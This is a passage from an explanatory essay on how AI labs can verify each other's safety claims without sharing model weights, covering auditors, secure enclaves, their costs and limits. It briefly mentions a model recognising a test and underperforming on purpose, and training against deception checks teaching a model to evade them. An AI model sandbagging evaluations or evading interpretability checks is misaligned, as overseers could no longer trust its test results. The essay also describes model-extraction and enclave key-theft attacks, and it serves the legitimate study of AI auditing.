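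Few other pairs of labs could copy the arrangement. Microsoft got its licence with money, computing power and a large shareholding, and its interests were tied to OpenAI's success from early on. According to *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), a German investors' report, the partnership brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in revenue in the financial year to June 2026. Two labs of similar size, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would have no obvious reason to pay each other on that scale for what each can make itself.

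### Answering questions about a model without handing it over

Rivals and regulators usually want facts about a model, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. A lab can provide many of these facts without sharing the weights.

The simplest method is remote access, in which an outsider sends questions and receives answers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models this way in 2025. The lab can limit the number of questions, but a limit is a poor defence against distillation. Anthropic's auditing agent produced about 52,000 turns of conversation in those tests, a third of the number of exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to DeepSeek. A contract that forbids training on the answers matters more than a limit on questions.

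A tester can learn more from a model that returns the probability of each possible next word along with its text, but those probabilities also reveal information about the model's structure. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them to reconstruct the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services. Labs should give competitors only text and save detailed outputs for testers they trust.

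An outside auditor can check more because it can examine the company's internal material. Toner suggests that auditors work in the company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement, so that sensitive material stays largely under the company's control. Other labs receive only the auditor's answers to questions agreed in advance, such as "Did the company test this exact version before release?"

Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576), so a competitor could get closer to a recipe by choosing its questions well. The lab and the auditor should settle the list of questions before the audit and leave out any about method that have no bearing on safety.

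### How sealed hardware works

Everyone still has to trust the auditor. A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer, could reduce the trust needed by running an agreed test without showing the weights to the tester or the questions to the lab.

The processor in such a machine contains secret numbers that the manufacturer burned in. It uses them to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so that the cloud company running the machine can't read it. It also uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's records and learn exactly which software will handle their data.

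*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the first use of this approach to protect one organisation's private model from another organisation's testers while hiding the test from the model's owner. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The test questions, which no model had ever processed, came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran the evaluation.

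1. The lab gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The tester gathers its questions and marking code.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud company. The renter can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks that the software is what they agreed.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a dummy model or a dummy test for the other to practise on.
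5. Both upload their real code and secrets in encrypted form.
6. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. Either may black out confidential passages, provided that a checking program confirms that those passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed should have it. The machine then shuts down and its encryption keys disappear.

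Trask and colleagues also tested the model with the Singapore government's AI safety institute, which supplied private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean setting. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK institute, had used the obsolete GPT‑2 and five rows of data. The team found that most of the remaining delay came from people negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

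A result is more useful to outsiders if the enclave signs it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built at the University of Cambridge, that does this. The enclave calculates fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the questions, runs the test, then signs a statement linking the score to that model and test and posts it to a public log. A customer can later connect to an enclave running the model and check that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log. Rival labs could use the same log to confirm each other's safety scores.

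### What the protection costs

The Cambridge prototype was very slow, mainly because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. It used a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a small model by current standards.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, sealed | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, unsealed | $2.61 | 2.04 |
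| AI chip, unsealed | $0.12 | 202 |

Running the model on ordinary processors cost about 22 times as much as using an AI chip, and running it in a sealed enclave multiplied that cost by about 2.2. A test of 10,000 questions with 1,000-token answers would take 63 days in the enclave, against 14 hours on the chip. Compressing the model also lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so the signed result was for a slightly worse model than the original.

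Newer AI chips can seal themselves, which removes most of this overhead. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at under 5%, but they took the figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the chips, rather than measuring it in their pilot. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, running models was 1–3% slower with the protection on. Training was 10–13% slower on eight chips, because the chips have to encrypt everything they send one another. With badly configured software, the slowdown was 30–40%.

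They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so independent measurements would be welcome. But their method is careful, and their result roughly matches what Nvidia reports. A 3% slowdown would add about 25 minutes to the 14-hour test. Companies already sell services of this kind. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs models in enclaves and lets users check which version of the model and its instructions they are using.

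### What a signed result can't show

The 2026 pilot still required some trust in Google, which owned the model, the cloud and the service that checked the enclave's signature. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Outsiders also could not rebuild part of the operating system to confirm that it matched its published source. This was acceptable for a first trial between organisations on good terms. OpenAI would be unwise to accept the same arrangement for testing a secret benchmark on Gemini, and would presumably ask for a machine hosted by someone other than Google.

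The seal holds only if the chip maker keeps its keys safe and does not collude with the cloud company. Asad and Grunseid measured speed but did not test the protection. In October 2025 other researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors using a device costing less than $1,000 attached to the server's memory. An attacker with such keys could forge a signature. The attack needs physical access to the server, which a rival that owns the data centre would have.

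A valid signature is also narrower than it sounds.

- It covers one set of weights. Unless customers can check fingerprints too, the lab could pass the test with a cautious model and sell a different one.
- It can't make a weak test strong. A model may do badly because the tester elicited its abilities poorly, or because it recognised a test and underperformed on purpose.
- It covers only questions that both sides set up in advance. A human tester who notices something odd can follow it up, whereas a new line of questioning in an enclave may mean another round of code review.
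- It contains nothing about how the lab trained the model.

Model size is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a light model, ran on a single chip. Trask and colleagues expect models with trillions of parameters to need clusters of sealed machines, but they have not tested such clusters. Asad and Grunseid tested models of up to 397 billion parameters on eight chips in one machine, and did not measure traffic between machines.

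### Safety facts that leave the recipe private

Labs can disclose a lot about safety without any special hardware. Toner lists information that overlaps very little with trade secrets, including test results, the goals a lab trains its models to pursue, and its reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient. She would add data on how far the lab has automated its own AI research.

| What the lab discloses | What others gain | What it reveals about the recipe |
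|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Warning of what models can now do | Almost nothing, though it shows how strong the model is |
| The behaviour the lab trains for | A standard to judge the model by | The aim of the training but little of the method |
| Why the lab thinks its safeguards are enough | Arguments that rivals can copy or criticise | Some details, which the lab can black out |
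| How much of its research AI does | Early notice if progress speeds up | Something about its pace |
| Training practices it has given up | A promise that other labs can match | One method that it does not use |

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish the behaviour they train for. Labs should make more use of the last row, because a lab can renounce a practice in one sentence without disclosing the thousands of choices it did make. Examples include the promise to keep chains of thought away from graders and Microsoft's statement that it did not distil other companies' models, although Microsoft said this mainly to reassure business customers about where its training data came from.

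Labs could also promise never to train on the private questions in a shared safety test, or never to reward a model for passing interpretability checks for deception. Training against such a check may just teach the model to evade it, so every lab has some reason to avoid this. These promises would give rivals hardly anything they could use to build a better model.

A lab can safely publish that it doesn't use a training practice, but giving the reason reveals a research result, such as that the practice made the model worse at coding. The lab's statement may also be false or out of date, and outsiders can't see whether it has quietly resumed the practice. An auditor could check the training code and records once or twice a year. The promise should also cover accidents, since a bug can expose a model to the wrong grader.
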